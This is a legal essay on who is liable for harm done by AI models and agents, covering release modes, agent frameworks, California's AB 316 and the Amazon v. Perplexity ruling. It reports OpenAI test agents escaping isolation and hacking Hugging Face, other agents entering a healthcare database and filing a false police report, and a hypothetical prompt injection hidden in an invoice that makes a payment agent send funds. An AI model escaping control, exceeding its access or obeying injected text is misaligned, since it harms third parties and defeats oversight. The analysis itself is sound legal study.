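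OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers instead, according to an April Wired report relayed by Currier (2026) in *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths*. The bill concerned disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. A developer of one of the most advanced models would not be liable for such a disaster if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

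Under the bill, a merely careless developer could owe damages if one patient were injured but nothing if a thousand were. The bill would also remove the threat of ordinary negligence claims for the disasters that most need preventing. Supporters could argue that no insurer would cover such losses.

### One attack and three kinds of release

Suppose a company called Alder trains a model that is good at programming. A criminal named Dan uses it to write ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers and delays an operation. The patient, Leah, suffers permanent injuries worth $3 million in damages. Dan has no money.

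If Alder hosts the model, Dan's requests pass through its servers. Suppose its monitoring software flagged his account twice and nobody at Alder checked. Leah then has evidence that Dan used the model to help write the ransomware and that Alder missed a chance to stop him. Her best claim is in negligence, because Alder's staff failed to read the warnings, which is not a defect in the model. Alder would answer that Dan could have switched to another model.

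If Alder publishes the weights for free, Dan can download them, remove the refusals and work offline. Leah might not learn which model he used unless the police seize his computer. She would then have to show that the release itself was careless. Her case would be strongest if Alder's own tests had shown the model could write working ransomware, and weakest if a dozen equally capable models were already available.

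Alder might instead sell Dan the weights along with technical support. That would plainly make it a commercial supplier, so product liability could apply if a judge accepts that the model is a product and Leah can show a defect. Alder could also have vetted Dan, since he is its customer. If its engineers realised what Dan was doing and kept helping him, they would have knowingly assisted an attack. That would put them in a worse position than the Exodus staff who recommended VPNs to users in Iran, and prosecutors might charge them with aiding the attack.

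Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* considers whether contracts could partly replace liability law. Alder's contract could make Dan responsible for any misuse, but that promise is worthless if he has no money. The contract also cannot take away Leah's claim, because she never signed it.

| | Hosted | Free weights | Sold with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What Alder can see** | Dan's requests | Nothing after the download | Dan's identity and his requests for help |
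| **Leah's best US claim** | Negligent monitoring | Negligent release | Negligent sale or support; perhaps product liability |
| **Her main difficulty** | Dan could have used another model | Proving that the release was careless and made a difference | Proving that Alder should have recognised the danger, or that the model was defective |
| **New EU product liability rules** | Apply, if the model is defective | Do not apply if the release was non-commercial and open source | Apply, if the model is defective |

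Even if Leah wins, the amount she collects depends on where she sues. Suppose a US jury finds Dan 80 percent responsible and Alder 20 percent. In some states Alder would owe only its share, $600,000, and Leah would never collect the rest. In others she could collect the full $3 million from Alder. The EU directive would also let her collect the full amount from Alder if the model was defective and no exemption applied. If Alder isn't liable at all, her best hope may be a claim against the hospital for failing to keep usable backups.

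## Who answers for an agent built on a general-purpose framework?

The person or business that deploys an AI agent usually answers for the contracts the agent makes. Responsibility for harm the agent causes is much less settled, and no court appears to have held the author of an agent framework liable for what someone else's agent did. In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that when an AI agent shops on Amazon, the shopper is probably the one accessing Amazon's computers, not the company that makes the agent.

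### Five parties to one action

OpenClaw is a free agent framework that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. By May 2026 it had about 373,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, according to the *OpenClaw* entry in an online guide to AI agents.

Suppose Ruth, who owns a bakery, messages her agent to reorder flour. The Gateway, a program on her laptop, passes the message to an AI model, along with a list of tools the model can use. The model replies with an instruction, such as opening the supplier's website. The Gateway carries it out and sends back the result, and the two repeat this until the order is complete. A plug-in written by a stranger might supply the steps for ordering from that website.

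Ruth's laptop hosts the agent here, but she could rent a server from a cloud company instead.

| | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Everything sent to a model on its servers; nothing if Ruth runs the model herself | The hosted model | Ruth's access to the hosted model |
| **Framework author** | Normally nothing | Future versions and their default settings | Normally nothing |
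| **Plug-in author** | Whatever the plug-in sends back | Future versions of the plug-in | Any online service the plug-in needs |
| **Host** | Activity on the machine | The machine | The machine |
| **User** | Nearly everything, if she looks | Settings, plug-ins and choice of model | The agent |

The framework's author normally sees nothing because OpenClaw keeps conversations and memory in files on the user's machine.

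The framework's author still influences every copy through the default settings. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that by default the agent can run commands on its user's computer without asking for approval, and that this is intentional and not a vulnerability in itself. It also warns that anyone who can message the agent shares its powers, and that users should assume the model can be manipulated. It says most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

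Perplexity, an AI company, has much more control over the Assistant, an agent in its Comet web browser. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity can therefore follow a task in progress, change how the Assistant handles it, or refuse to continue.

### Contracts made by software

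American law has long allowed people to make contracts through software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two of these programs can form a binding contract even if nobody has read the terms. The official comments on the Act treat such a program as a tool and attribute its actions to the person using it.

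If Ruth's agent orders 500 kilograms of flour instead of 50, the supplier can therefore probably hold her to the order. She might not be bound if the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake, as it would if a small bakery ordered 50 tonnes. The framework's author is not a party to the contract either way.

Agency law concerns people and companies that act for others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. If an employee carelessly injures someone at work, the employer owes damages even if the employer took every care. Someone who uses a tool is normally liable only for her own carelessness, so a person injured by Ruth's agent would have to show, for example, that Ruth gave it too much power or supervised it too little.

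*AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on this subject, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

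### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Lawmakers passed the bill, AB 316, to rule out that argument before any defendant won with it.

The statute removes one defence but does not make anyone liable, so a claimant still has to prove every part of the case. The law firm Baker Botts puts it a little too strongly when it describes the statute as shifting accountability to whoever built, modified or deployed the system. Business groups had worried that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final version lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

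The statute may not apply to a framework's author. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a framework with no model attached infers nothing. A claimant could argue that the framework and the model together form such a system, and that the author developed part of it. This dispute may not matter much in practice, because an author's best defence is usually that the user chose the model, the settings and the accounts, and the statute leaves that defence available.

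### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity had also decided not to label the Assistant's visits, although labels would have let Amazon block them.

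Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she considered the Assistant's access unauthorised because Amazon had refused it, even though users had allowed it.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith did not decide whose permission counts, because he thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or company, not a piece of software. Perplexity's servers communicated with the user's browser, and only the browser communicated with Amazon. Smith concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool.

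Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it. He also noted that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so judges must resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken that law, prosecutors might be able to charge ordinary shoppers with helping.

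Access cannot depend only on whether there was a direct connection, because a hacker who secretly takes over a stranger's computer and uses it to enter a bank's system has surely accessed that system. Smith allowed for such cases by declining to decide whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry. He also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and said that Amazon could still restrict agents through its customer terms of service.

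Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case can therefore return to Chesney without the injunction.

EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the decision because users operate the tool. The reasoning protects framework authors even more than Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers helped direct the Assistant, whereas the author of a self-hosted framework may have no connection to the task. But the ruling leaves users more exposed to liability. Someone who knowingly sends an agent into a computer system she is not authorized to enter could break the law herself. If the agent breaks in without her knowledge, prosecutors may be unable to convict anyone under the federal provision, because she did not intend the access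 and the author did not access anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A similar problem arises in suits over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and other code. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated. Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents got into the company's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

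No court is yet known to have held anyone responsible, but several claimants want OpenAI held responsible. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued the company on 29 September under California's hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group cited AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

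AB 316 may not help the nonprofit enough. It prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its agents acted autonomously. But the hacking law applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer or cause someone to access it, so the nonprofit must still prove what OpenAI knew. AB 316 covers AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, but these agents entered Hugging Face's servers, not the nonprofit's.

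California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on different grounds on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This theory fits the facts better, since it concerns what the company did before the agents escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants the court to impose civil penalties, make OpenAI give up profits from the allegedly risky practices, and order it to change them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

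Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in November over a wider set of incidents. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that one agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and another gave Philadelphia police a false report.

OpenAI both developed the models that attacked Hugging Face and ran the test, so it has no customer to blame. If an agent on Ruth's laptop had carried out the attack, Ruth, the framework's author and the model's developer could each have blamed the others. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

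### An agent that pays bills in cryptocurrency

Imagine a programmer named Omar publishes a free framework for paying bills in ether. Ruth connects it to her email and tells it to pay her suppliers. A thief emails her a fake invoice with hidden instructions to the model. The model follows them and sends the thief 5 ether in a payment that nobody can reverse.

Omar might be treated as a money transmitter, and Ruth might separately sue him for negligence. Under the control test, which Judge Failla rejected, he is a money transmitter only if he can move users' money.

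If the keys are on Ruth's device, Omar cannot move her ether, so he passes the control test. He could still have been careless, for example if his framework pays new recipients without asking for approval and he knew that thieves could exploit this. But Ruth would probably lose a negligence suit against him. Courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, Omar's licence disclaims liability, and Ruth let an agent that reads strangers' emails spend her money without a limit.

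If the keys are on Omar's server, he can send Ruth's ether anywhere. That makes him a transmitter even under the narrowest reading of the law. It also helps Ruth's negligence claim, because a judge is more likely to find that he owed her a duty to protect her money if he agreed to look after it and could have stopped the payment.

If Omar and Ruth split control of payments, Omar can avoid being a transmitter and still be liable for failing to stop the theft. Suppose each payment needs one key on Ruth's device and another on Omar's server, which checks the payment before signing. Omar would again pass the control test under FinCEN's guidance. But he has promised to check payments, and people who take on a protective task generally have to perform it carefully. If his server approved 5 ether for an address Ruth had never paid before, she would have good evidence against him.

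The control test is harder to apply to the model's developer. When Ruth's framework uses a model on a company's servers, the model's output determines when her agent pays, even though her device holds the key. A regulator who read the test very literally might say that the company controls her money, since it could make the model order a payment to the company. That would be a strange result, because the company has no right to her ether and may not know that her agent handles any.

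### A directory, automatic updates and a fee

Suppose Omar leaves the keys with users but starts a plug-in directory and chooses what to list. OpenClaw has such a directory, ClawHub, which its *Security Policy* lists among the project's own repositories. Omar can refuse or remove a plug-in, a power the developers of Tornado Cash did not have over a thief's deposit. Removal does not delete copies that people have already installed. But if users report that a plug-in steals keys and he leaves it up, he has specific knowledge of the danger and an easy way to reduce it.

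Omar would increase his risk by adding a badge to show that he had checked a plug-in, because users might rely on it. Section 230, which protected Apple in the iCloud case, might cover his listing of a stranger's plug-in, but probably not his own assurance that the plug-in was safe.

Automatic updates give the developer much more power, because he can repair most copies within hours rather than publish a fix that he cannot make anyone install. Ignoring a flaw he knows about therefore looks much more careless. He could also send out an update that copies users' keys to his server, which would let him take their money even though he does not hold it. He would answer that theft is not part of his normal operations, and a regulator who followed FinCEN's guidance would probably look at who holds the keys in ordinary use.

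Updates also weaken the split-key design. Omar could push an update that makes Ruth's device sign any payment he wants, then add his own signature. He could give up this power by requiring users to approve each update, but some would then keep using unsafe versions.

A 1 percent fee on each payment would give Omar no control over the money, but it would make his project look more like the business Failla described when she let Storm's case go to trial, especially if he also ran a website and advertised. It would also make him a commercial supplier, which matters for product liability, and make it harder for him to ask for the leniency a judge might show a volunteer. Donations would be safer because they do not depend on how much money his users move.

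The directory and the updates let Omar change the software on other people's machines, refuse plug-ins and perhaps disable a user's copy. This makes him much more like an operator, even though he never has custody of the money. The fee gives him a reason to keep running the service.

### Should the duty fall on authors or deployers?

Authors can often prevent harm with the least effort. If Omar made his framework ask before paying anyone new, he would protect every user who kept the default. Otherwise, thousands of people like Ruth would each have to learn about the danger and find the right setting. Authors also tend to understand the risks better than users do. A claimant could use the warning from OpenClaw's developers about manipulated models as evidence that they foresaw the danger, and then ask why they let the agent run commands without approval. The developers could answer that they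 told users about both the danger and the lack of approval, and that people who see constant requests for approval soon stop reading them.

Deployers know what their agents can reach, but a volunteer author cannot check how each user has set up the software. The same default could be harmless on a spare laptop and reckless on a computer that holds patients' records. OpenClaw's licence also lets anyone alter the code, so someone may have removed the author's safeguards by the time an agent does harm. If authors owed damages for everything users did, some would stop publishing, and more people would have to rely on hosted agents whose makers can see users' data.

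The case for holding deployers responsible is stronger for decisions about a particular task, such as how much an agent may spend, than for defaults and known flaws, whose importance an ordinary user may not recognize. A limited duty for authors to choose reasonable defaults, and to fix or warn about serious flaws while they maintain the software, would be a light burden for most volunteers. Businesses that deploy agents should have to do more, since they can restrict an agent's accounts and keep records of what it does.

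Neither duty helps if an agent causes harm even though everyone was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If Ruth's agent emptied a stranger's account despite sensible defaults and close supervision, the stranger would have no negligence claim against her or Omar. Lawmakers could make deployers pay regardless of fault and require them to carry insurance. A company with a thousand agents could probably absorb that cost, but a bakery might be better off ordering its flour without an agent.
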